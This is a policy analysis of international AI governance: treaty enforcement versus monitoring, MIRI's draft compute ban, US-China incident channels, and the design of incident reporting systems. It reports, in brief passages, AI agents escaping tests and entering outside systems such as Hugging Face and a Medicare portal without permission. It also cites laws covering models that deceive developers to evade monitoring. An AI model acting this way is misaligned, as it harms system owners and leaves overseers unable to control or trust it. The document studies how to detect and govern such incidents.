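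Disagreement over thresholds and the limits of current tests make that gap more serious. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the lowest threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Scholefield and colleagues leave the choice of a number to the institutes. They also quote the British institute's admission that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. An institute may be able to run the most thorough tests only on models from its own country. If so, other states would have to trust American officials to halt an American company on uncertain evidence.

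Scholefield and colleagues also concede a point to those who favor monitoring first. They think the public and policymakers may act only after concrete harm, so they call incident reporting "crucial" groundwork for the treaty. Reporting would be mandatory for companies and open to citizens.

The strictest proposal is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at every mental task, until people know how to build it safely. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and supervision for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover new training runs as large as those used for some models already released by 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

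Monitoring would centre on chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a supervised facility. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden data centres, whistleblowers would receive protection and asylum, and a state would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. States would also restrict research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, training that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. Scher and colleagues give this as another reason not to wait, since supervisors would have to watch far smaller clusters.

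The penalties rise in steps. A state that broke the agreement could face extra monitoring, the surrender of its AI hardware and sanctions. As a last resort, other states could sabotage the offending project by cyberattack or destroy the hardware by military force, and members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression. A state could withdraw after a year's notice, but only if it gave up its large chip clusters or made them inoperable.

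The draft agreement's enforcement is weakest against its most powerful members. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as a bilateral agreement between the United States and China that others would join later. Those two states would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so either could veto an inspection of its own laboratories and presumably also a finding against itself. The remaining restraints on them are each other's intelligence services and the right of any member to act alone on credible evidence. These may deter violations, but relying on them is dangerous. Against countries that stay outside, MIRI relies on the coalition's control of advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing.

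Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will for any of this. An appendix sketches a hypothetical path that starts with joint declarations and shared information, then moves on to secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The American and Chinese channel of September 2026 resembles part of that second stage. Scher and colleagues drafted military penalties, but they can also imagine monitoring coming before enforcement. Unlike most supporters of monitoring first, they have already written the legal text for what should follow.

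### Easy treaties and easy compliance

Downs and colleagues, replying to the managerial theory of compliance, accept that states mostly keep their treaties and that enforcement is rare. But they deny that high compliance shows the lack of enforcement to be harmless.

They compare the theorists to a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music lessons have hurt the local orchestras. She counts the mistakes at 30 concerts and finds as few in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 per cent, as in a district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras that rehearsed less may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose how demanding their treaties are. They seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect members to break, so if they cannot enforce a demanding one, they will tend to sign an undemanding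 one and comply with it.

Downs and colleagues define depth of cooperation as the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. One of their examples of a shallow treaty is SALT II, an American and Soviet arms agreement of the 1970s, which would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what both sides already planned. Another is the Montreal Protocol, since they say most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified it. Where rules did become steadily more demanding, as in world trade and European integration, enforcement grew along with them.

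In a model of two countries setting tariffs, deeper agreements need heavier punishment. Without a treaty, each country would charge a tariff of 100 per cent. Each gains from mutual cuts, but gains still more by raising its own tariff while the other keeps its word. As the cuts deepen, this temptation grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. To sustain a cut of 5 per cent, the injured country has to be ready to suspend cooperation for two periods after a breach. Longer suspensions sustain deeper cuts, but even if one breach ended cooperation for ever, the countries could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5 per cent, but the link between deeper cuts and heavier punishment does not.

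The historical evidence is less clear-cut than the model. From 1954 to 1978, for instance, oil tankers discharged between three and thirty times as much oil as the law allowed. After 1978 governments required separate ballast tanks instead, and compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. But a missing tank is much easier to spot than a discharge at sea. Because detection and punishment improved together, we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

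Some deep agreements also have little enforcement behind them. One is the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe, although Downs and colleagues suspect that the political transformation of the Soviet Union explains much of that case. They admit that strongly enforced treaties are too rare for a proper statistical test, and that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, gives some support to enforcement. It found treaties more effective when they concerned trade or finance and contained enforcement mechanisms.

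None of this shows that enforcement has to come first. Downs and colleagues say that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement, and that more demanding agreements need more. Their argument is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to ban large training runs by consent alone, since the leading states would have to give up a great deal. It is a smaller problem for a warning network. A duty to report minor malfunctions is shallow because most companies lose little by keeping it, but a duty to report an incident that could end a company's biggest contract is deep. A good record of reporting minor malfunctions would be almost no evidence of whether a company would report that kind of incident.

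### What it takes to deter a cheat

A short calculation shows how monitoring and punishment combine. Suppose that breaking a rule is worth G to a company or state, that p is the chance that others detect the breach, and that F is the penalty that follows detection. A party that cares only about its expected gains and losses complies when

p × F > G.

If the gain from cheating is 100 and the chance of detection is 0.5, a penalty of 150 averages out to 75, which is less than the gain. The penalty must exceed 200 to deter cheating. The table gives the threshold for other chances of detection.

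| Chance of detection | With a gain of 100, the penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 125 |
| 1 | 100 |

Better monitoring makes a large difference near the top of the table, where governments might otherwise need penalties too severe to be credible. But the necessary penalty never falls below 100, so if the law caps the fine at 80, a company that is certain to be caught still gains 20 by breaking the rule.

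The calculation also assumes that punishment follows detection, which it often doesn't. After the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, Japan built warships well over the agreed size. Downs and colleagues cite a historian's finding that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to the ones it knew about. Let q be the chance that governments punish a breach once they have detected it. The condition becomes

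p × q × F > G.

If the chance of detection (p) is 0.5 and the chance of punishment after detection (q) is 0.2, the penalty has to exceed 1,000. Perfect monitoring would reduce that threshold to 500, while certain punishment would reduce it to 200 with monitoring unchanged. In this example, a government with one unit of political effort should use it to strengthen the willingness to punish.

Monitoring can provide most of the deterrence itself when it detects cheating early enough to prevent any gain. Chayes and Chayes, quoted by Downs and colleagues, made a similar point that likely discovery "reduces the expected benefits" of cheating. If inspectors find a forbidden training run in its first week and the government cuts the power, the developer has spent money and has no model, but this still requires someone with the authority to cut the power.

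### Reputation, reciprocity and domestic courts

The penalty in the formula need not come from an international body. A company that breaks a rule may lose customers, staff and the confidence of regulators. If a state breaks a rule, others may stop keeping their commitments to it. A national court may also order damages. Suppose there is no official penalty, but exposure would cost a company 70 in lost business and 50 in damages, a total of 120. With a 0.9 chance of detection, the expected loss is 108 and the company complies. With a 0.5 chance, it is 60 and the company cheats. In this case better monitoring can replace an international penalty, because others punish the company once they know what it did.

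This is a substantial qualification, and Downs and colleagues largely accept it. They count unilateral action, domestic law and links to other bargains as enforcement, and they suspect that these decentralised methods work best. The claim that somebody has to impose a loss at least as large as the gain from a violation still stands, but it does not follow that a global AI body needs its own power to punish.

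Whether the substitutes are large enough depends on the rule. Reputation matters to a company that sells to hospitals and governments if those customers can buy elsewhere. Reciprocity works well in trade, where a state can answer one tariff with another, but badly for a ban on dangerous models. A state that retaliated by training its own would add to the danger, so it would have to restrict access to chips or markets instead. Courts can make a company pay for a late report if a legislature has passed the law and the company has assets they can seize, but they can do much less against a government that has decided to race to develop AI.

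The model also assumes that a rule affects behavior only through the penalty for breaking it. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, describes how realists, who explain world politics by power and interest, pushed aside the study of compliance after the Second World War, until other scholars argued that law and institutions matter. If officials feel bound by a rule because it is law, they may comply even when they would gain more by breaking it.

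These omissions considerably weaken the case for international penalties when a company that courts and customers can punish breaks a duty to report. They weaken it least for limits on frontier training. A government that believes the first superintelligence will decide the balance of power would put the gain from cheating far above 100, and bad publicity is unlikely to make up the difference.

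## The case for drafting both now, and the case against a global body

Governments that refuse penalties in ordinary times may accept them after a disaster. If so, when states can adopt either monitoring or enforcement will depend largely on events, and diplomats would do better to draft both now than to argue about which comes first. Others reject the choice because they want no global body to do either job. They would rely on national law, direct lines of communication between rival governments and small groups of allies.

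### Agreements kept ready for a crisis

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, has worked out the first view in some detail. Its researchers hold that governments in a crisis tend to rush into force something that already exists, at least on paper, and rarely invent a new kind of governance. They therefore want states to prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements on AI, which diplomats would draft in calm conditions and governments would adopt when an emergency, a scandal or a change in political opinion gave them the chance. Governments adopted two nuclear conventions within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, which shows that they can move fast at such moments.

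Chatham House sets three conditions:

1. The core of the agreement must be fixed in advance. States settle its scope, the main obligations, the wording and, in general terms, how to manage compliance and enforcement.
2. The rest must be adaptable. Drafters write it in modules, for different sectors, actors and institutions, so that governments can pick the ones that match the crisis and amend them later.
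3. Whoever carries out the agreement must be ready to use enforcement mechanisms that already exist, alone or alongside new ones.

For cases like the Medicare breach, such a protocol might contain a fixed duty to notify any government whose systems an agent had entered. It might add a module for public databases, with its own deadline, and leave fines to each country's existing privacy regulator.

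The researchers' main example concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States led the drafting of an amendment to the Montreal Protocol to phase them down, and the full text was ready years before states agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. In informal meetings alongside the official negotiations, delegates could also try out ideas without committing their governments. Chatham House suggests that the UN's Global Dialogue could let diplomats do the same for AI.

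The Kigali Amendment is good evidence that a draft can wait for years and still be useful. It is weaker evidence about crises, because the delegates were not responding to a sudden disaster. They were also amending a treaty that nearly every state had already joined, and they knew which chemicals they wanted to restrict. Diplomats drafting for an AI crisis have no such treaty to amend and cannot know what the crisis will be.

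Drafters may well prepare for the wrong crisis. A protocol on AI-designed pathogens, for example, might set duties for companies that synthesise DNA and create a direct line between health ministries. Little of it would apply if the crisis turned out to be a swarm of AI agents moving through hospital computers. Ministers under pressure to act might adopt it anyway, because it would be the only text available.

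Modules reduce this danger, but unevenly. Almost any AI crisis would call for a list of contacts, a duty to warn the affected country, an order to preserve the agent's logs and a power to halt a system temporarily. Diplomats can also decide in advance who judges a breach and what penalties are available. They will find it much harder to specify in advance what developers may not do, because that depends on which danger materialises. Drafting modules in advance therefore suits monitoring and emergency response better than enforcement.

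Chatham House is also not quite consistent about enforcement. The first condition requires states to agree on it in outline, yet Chatham House counts it as an advantage that drafters can defer "complex questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty limitations" until states approve the agreement. Approval would come during or just after the crisis, leaving ministers the least time for the hardest questions. If the draft omits penalties, it is only a monitoring agreement, and states would still have to negotiate enforcement.

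A draft also cannot create political will, as the researchers acknowledge. If a protocol had been ready when the Security Council discussed frontier AI in September 2026, the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches would have given governments an obvious occasion to adopt it, but the American government would very probably still have opposed it.

Chatham House wants some measures put in place now. The UN's technology office could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks that AI causes. Outside groups could monitor AI systems' public behavior for unusual patterns, much as regulators monitor markets. Governments could pass emergency powers, subject to court oversight, that let officials demand data or temporarily restrict a system when predefined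 conditions are met.

This amounts to modest monitoring and national emergency powers now, with stronger versions of both drafted for later. The combination is sensible for crises that people survive, but it has the same defect as monitoring first if the crisis is irreversible, because the rules would take effect after the harm.

### Red lines and incidents at the Athens Roundtable

The Athens Roundtable, a recurring conference on AI and law, worked on both halves of the problem without waiting for a crisis. Its 2025 meeting, held in London on 4 December, brought together more than 140 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. In one closed session, participants looked for diplomatic routes to measurable and enforceable red lines. In another, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed how to prevent and prepare for serious AI incidents.

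The organisers explain in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* that red lines define what is unacceptable, while incident reports supply evidence for choosing, adjusting and enforcing those lines. A ban on systems that copy themselves, for example, would need a test that distinguishes an escape from a routine backup. Regulators who had read reports of real cases would write a better test and would know which companies to ask about it.

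The session on incidents concluded that reporting requirements without enforcement "document incidents faster without preventing them". That goes too far, since a prompt warning can protect others even without a penalty. The criticism is fairer when a developer knows about a danger and carries on.

One idea that gained support was a graduated system, in which reporting would be mandatory for severe incidents and voluntary for near misses. The experts did not settle whether a disclosure should automatically bring regulatory consequences or only add to a record of evidence. A government that wanted to introduce monitoring and enforcement together would have to decide this early, because companies' lawyers would ask about it before the first report.

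The Future Society notes that the recommendations do not represent a consensus. It also helped to launch the red-lines call, so its enthusiasm for pursuing both at once is unsurprising. Holding two sessions on one day is easy, but negotiating two agreements at once would be much harder for a small foreign ministry with one official for all of technology policy.

### The American and Chinese positions

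The American government opposes global governance of AI, whichever step comes first. At the Security Council, Kratsios warned against a drift "toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation recorded. He added that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to the Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts President Trump's blunter attack with the appeals that Amodei and Altman were about to make at the UN, and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that he wants to leave AI "exactly where it is".

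The case against a global body is stronger than these remarks suggest. National governments already hold the powers that matter. An American court can order OpenAI to hand over an agent's logs, whereas a UN inspector would need the US government's permission. Most frontier developers are in two countries, whose governments could reach an agreement much faster than 193 states could. And a state that leads in AI has reason to fear that its rivals would use a global body to slow it down.

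Russia's deputy ambassador took a related position at the same meeting. 尚 and 谭 report that he wanted people to keep control of AI but each state to decide on the controls, with international dialogue proceeding by consensus among governments. Under a consensus rule, any government could block a penalty, including the one whose company had caused the harm.

National law works best when the developer, the victim and the regulator are in the same country. When an American AI agent enters an Australian portal, the American regulator can act but has much less reason to, because the people harmed do not vote in American elections. A purely national system would leave Australia in roughly the same position as in 2026.

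China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued for the opposite arrangement, at least in principle. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account of his speech, carried by the Fujian news site 东南网 as *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI, with a larger voice for developing countries. He hoped that states would soon form a global framework with broad consensus. In a single sentence on AI risks, he asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, without specifying which should come first. The account doesn't mention inspections or penalties.

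Fu gave at least as much attention to what China opposes. He criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology and pressure on countries to choose sides, which he said would split technical standards and leave systems incompatible. He also defended every country's right to choose its own AI products. These are complaints about American policy, and a delegate could support all of them without wanting an AI inspectorate. Fu returned to the theme on 24 November, warning the Council against "overstretching the concept of national security" and erecting technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

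The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) fairly and cautiously describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. China has a veto in the Security Council and could expect a consensus-based framework to respect its wishes. Nobody will learn how much oversight of its own laboratories China would accept until someone proposes a specific inspection.

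### Coalitions of like-minded states

Small groups of states offer a middle course. The Center on International Cooperation describes AI governance as moving at three scales at once: coalitions of like-minded states, the narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's new universal forums, where the other efforts might eventually come together. Canada and 19 other countries acted as one such coalition in September, when they jointly called for stronger oversight.

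Chatham House thinks the most feasible first step for allies is to create rapid-response teams of technical experts who would diagnose an AI incident and help contain it across borders, similar to how the WHO convenes medical experts during outbreaks. Chatham House would place the teams in the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members already test models together and in some cases have agreements with developers. It would also build on groups in which governments already share information, such as the G7, the EU, ASEAN or the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

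A coalition can also combine monitoring with enforcement more easily than the UN can. Its members could agree that a developer that hides a serious incident from one of them loses public contracts in all of them. Few companies could ignore the combined purchasing of twenty rich countries. But most of the leading developers are based in the United States, so the coalition would lack power over them at home unless it won over the US government, which dislikes foreign oversight.

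Fu raised a real risk of separate and incompatible systems, even if his motives are mixed. China has its own candidate for a central body, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Fu called the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited other countries to join. If one group of states counts near misses as incidents and another counts only proven harm, their warnings will be hard to combine. A country that buys AI from both sides might have to report the same event twice, or feel pressure to report it to only one side.

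### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September, American and Chinese officials discussed AI at the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue within those consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and to add a channel for AI incidents.

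The two governments' accounts broadly match, but the White House uses the term "super intelligence" while the Chinese government has kept "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes an AI dialogue about risks and benefits, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) calls the one-page Chinese statement light on details. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It also said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

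The new term may be only branding. But if American officials took it literally, they might decide that an incident involving an ordinary model fell outside the channel's scope, while their Chinese counterparts expected a call about it.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that the United States and China would keep competing but had to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings, and that they would share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each government would be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the public statements omit who would staff the channel, which incidents qualify, and what either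 side should do after an alert.

These gaps matter even for the limited aim of avoiding misunderstandings. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and gets into the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American addresses. American officials could call within the hour to say it was an accident and explain how to stop the agent. But if they thought the event too minor to report, Beijing might take their silence as a sign of an attack, because a channel for reporting accidents existed. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, says that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

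A short policy paper, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, shows what a more complete agreement might contain. Governments would report within 48 hours when an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. The report would cover the model, the failure, whether it was contained, its impact and the next steps. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties, because the paper's premise is that mistrust rules out anything stronger. The 48 hours would run from the incident itself, so a government could miss the deadline before learning of the incident.

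Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The United States had tightened restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. On 20 November, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

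The principle about military decisions is worth having, though outsiders would find it extremely hard to verify, and it does not define what counts as an incident. It is unclear whether officials held the promised November round of the dialogue as a separate meeting, or whether the channel is ready for use. As of 17 November, EconoTimes had found no announced date for the round.

### A first stage or a substitute

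The policy paper on bilateral reporting treats a direct line between Washington and Beijing as groundwork for an international AI safety body, and the line could serve that purpose. If American and Chinese officials agree on a definition of an incident and a form for reporting it, other governments would have strong reasons to adopt both, since most of them use models from one country or the other. The two governments could then admit new members one at a time, with much less argument than in a UN negotiation.

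But for now, the channel looks more like an alternative to a wider system than the beginning of one. The secrecy that makes a private line acceptable to rivals also makes it hard to open to other countries. Each side will say more if it trusts the other to keep the details secret, so having 50 governments listening would make both say less. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, often cited as a model, was never extended to other capitals. The American government has also stated that it does not want global governance of AI, so it presumably does not see the channel as a step towards it.

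States outside the channel still benefit, because it makes a war that starts with a misread AI accident a little less likely, and such a war would harm them too. But the channel does not entitle them to a warning. On the terms Bessent described, if an American agent broke into another Australian portal, the United States might tell China and would have no obligation under the channel to tell Australia. Australia could hope to hear through the Five Eyes. Barbados doesn't have that option, and it would probably also have fewer engineers to find the agent on its own.

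Outsiders also have no say in which breaches count as serious. Two great powers worried about being attacked will set the threshold with their own power grids and armed forces in mind, and a breach that exposed every patient record in a small country might fall below it. That country also couldn't find out whether the two governments had known about the breach and agreed to keep quiet. Washington and Beijing could remove much of this disadvantage without a global body by promising to warn every country whose systems a reported agent had entered.

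## How a real-time international incident system would work

A promise to warn every affected country does little unless someone notices the incident, knows whom to tell and is required to tell them quickly. Other industries have spent decades on this problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines how nine of them handle incident reports in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare. It identifies seven choices that designers of an AI reporting system would also face.

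| Design choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning how to prevent harm, or holding someone accountable for it |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, their employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has developed | A hazard, a hazardous situation, a near miss or actual harm |
| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary or required by law |
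| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What the recipient does next | Share the information, publish it, audit the company or take regulatory action |

Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. Warning people in time is a third goal. Engineers can learn a great deal from a report that arrives after six months, and a court can use it, but it comes too late for the people who might have blocked an intrusion.

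### What companies must report

Existing definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm has to occur. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, counts an event if it leads, even indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The EU AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident", for an event that causes a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Neither definition includes near misses, but the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers help to fill, also accepts near misses and alleged harms.

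California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require harm:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.

The fourth does not. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test meant to provoke such behavior. The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition.

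A warning system has a serious defect if it counts an incident only after harm has occurred. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that a developer may see a thief copy a model's weights, or see a model help somebody with a weapon, but will rarely see what happens afterwards. The people who later see the harm may not know that a model was involved. High thresholds cause a similar problem. California's law treats a risk as catastrophic at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 users could fall below both thresholds.

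Rules that cover only products on the market would also miss incidents that happen during testing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also being tested. The owner of a computer that an agent attacks needs a warning just as much whether or not the agent is on sale.

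An international system should cover near misses, including those in training and testing. It can't cover all of them, because minor cases, such as a chatbot almost giving bad advice, would take up too much of its staff's time. To begin with, it would be enough to cover cases in which an agent enters or persistently probes an outside system without permission, somebody steals model weights, or a developer finds that it cannot stop a model.

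The OECD has also drawn up a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident, which it hopes will become a global benchmark. If every country used it, officials could compare a report from Brazil with one from Japan. But nobody should have to complete 29 entries while an AI agent is still out of control. The first notice needs only the names of the company and the model, the systems affected, what the model did, whether it is still doing so, and the telephone number of an engineer who can answer questions. The rest can follow over the next few weeks.

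### Who reports, and to whom

Developers hold most of the early evidence but have the least reason to report it. Gomez and colleagues call this detection asymmetry and say it supports a legal duty to report. But developers cannot see everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors also uncovered influence campaigns that Russian military intelligence ran with AI-generated articles, and they did so without any data from AI companies.

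Aviation deals with scattered knowledge by accepting reports from almost everyone. The American aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers, technicians and others. One study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that the regulator's reporting systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the database and added details to another 7 per cent. An AI incident system would likewise need to accept reports from victims, researchers and a company's own engineers.

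Existing legal duties are much patchier. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, among them the EU, Britain, India, Brazil and South Korea. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of incident reporting. Eight jurisdictions had none, and France and Germany had only those in EU law. Nine of the 27 provisions are addressed to companies that provide AI. Only three of those nine are binding and in force, and all three are EU law.

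Elsewhere, the reporting duty falls on somebody else or uses a channel built for another purpose. South Korea's voluntary guidelines direct financial companies to report AI incidents to their usual supervisor. In Brazil and Japan, public bodies report to other parts of the same state. Using an existing channel saves time and money, since the regulator already knows the companies, but the channel keeps its original criteria for what must be reported. An AI incident that involves no leak of personal data, service outage or suspicious payment may not fit any of the existing forms.

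An international system would be faster if a company sent the same short notice to its home authority, the international office and the owner of the affected system at the same time. The arrangement that looks simplest on paper is for each company to report to its own government, which passes the report to an international office, which tells the victim's government. Each of those three handovers can add delay, for example if an official is away. In the Medicare case, OpenAI and the Australian government lost time with fewer handovers.

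The EU took a small step in this direction with a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It requires some providers to report directly to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, instead of through member states. Governments outside the EU would find this harder to accept, because their companies would be telling foreigners about embarrassing events before their own ministers had been briefed. These governments could keep some control by allowing direct notices only for events on the short list.

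### News databases and live alerts

Several organisations already collect reports of AI incidents, but their websites are not the beginnings of an alarm system. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches the news media for reports of harm and classifies what it finds. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and its editors recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. That rise may reflect more incidents, more journalists looking for them, or both.

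A database built from news reports can include an event only after it becomes public. It is useful for spotting trends and reminding regulators of similar past incidents elsewhere. But it cannot warn anyone about an intrusion that only the developer knows about, however often its software searches the news.

A live system would draw on operational records. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automated checks that AI companies already run. Fast filters screen what goes into and comes out of a model, slower programs re-examine whatever the filters flag, and other monitors periodically search the logs for problems the filters missed. An international office would need companies to connect their internal alarms to an external duty to report, but it would not need the logs themselves. When an engineer confirmed an event on the short list, a notice would go out routinely. Companies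 would have to set the alarms carefully, because people have to sort real incidents from false alarms and can review only so many a day.

Wei and Heim found that eight of the nine industries had reporting systems besides independent databases. American dam engineers have both. One programme keeps a directory of past dam incidents and a notification database that it updates in real time, and state, federal and industry engineers wrote its guidelines together. The existing AI databases lack that kind of support from companies and governments.

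### How fast

The main deadlines are far apart.

| Rule | Time allowed for the report |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; otherwise 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" |
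| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| India, two guidelines from the national cyber-emergency team | 6 hours |
| Brazil, rules for AI in the courts | 72 hours |

Article 55 of the Act, which covers the most capable models, sets no specific deadlines for reporting incidents. The code of practice adds them, but a company that has 15 days to report an incident is not reporting in real time.

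Schwab and colleagues concluded that reporting periods are not comparable across the jurisdictions they studied. Only six of the 27 provisions state a definite period. Most of the others use terms such as "promptly" or "immediately", leave the period to future rules or do not mention time. Even the stated periods are hard to rank. India's six-hour limit applies to cyber incidents in general, and Brazil's 72-hour limit applies to courts, not AI companies. Schwab and colleagues also argue that nobody can breach a duty that has no time limit, and 19 of the provisions specify no consequence for a breach.

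An international system could set its own reporting deadline without waiting for these laws to converge. Seventy-two hours is a reasonable maximum for the first notice, since companies in Europe already have that long to report a leak of personal data. An ongoing attack should require a call within hours.

When a reporting deadline starts to run matters as much as how long it is. If it runs from the incident itself, it can pass before anyone knows the incident happened. But if it runs from when the company becomes aware, a company that rarely checks its logs can report months after the incident and still comply with the law. A sensible compromise would start the deadline at awareness and also require developers to search their agents' outside activity for incidents every day.

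### How investigators confirm a report

The office has to balance speed against accuracy at this point, because it will usually be late if it confirms everything before warning anyone, and recipients will soon ignore it if it forwards every claim. Some incident databases label a suspected cause "known" or "potential". Alerts could use the same labels, so that a hospital would know whether a cause was established or still only suspected. The office would send a correction when it learned more.

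The office would need evidence from both the owner of the affected system, who can show what arrived and when, and the developer, who can show the agent's instructions and actions and which permissions somebody had changed. Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records, such as who approved the agent's task and which safeguards the company believed it had. All of this can disappear quickly, so the first request after any notice should be to preserve the logs, before anyone argues about what they mean.

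When several agents work together, their records may be hard to piece into one sequence of events, and Sidhu and colleagues doubt that current memory systems for agents are good enough for an investigation. Wei and Heim also consider AI incident investigation immature. A new office would be wise to promise less certainty than an air accident investigator can, at least in its first years.

### When an incident becomes international

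Most incidents need no international response. Gomez and colleagues have proposed eight criteria for identifying the ones that do. An assessor applies the criteria in order, and the first two are filters.

1. AI causation. Did AI help to cause the event, and how confident is the assessor? If it played no part, the assessor discards the case.
2. Scope. Do existing rules exclude the area, as many do for military uses? If so, the assessor discards the case.
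3. Immediate escalation. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody extract model weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these triggers escalation at once, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm.
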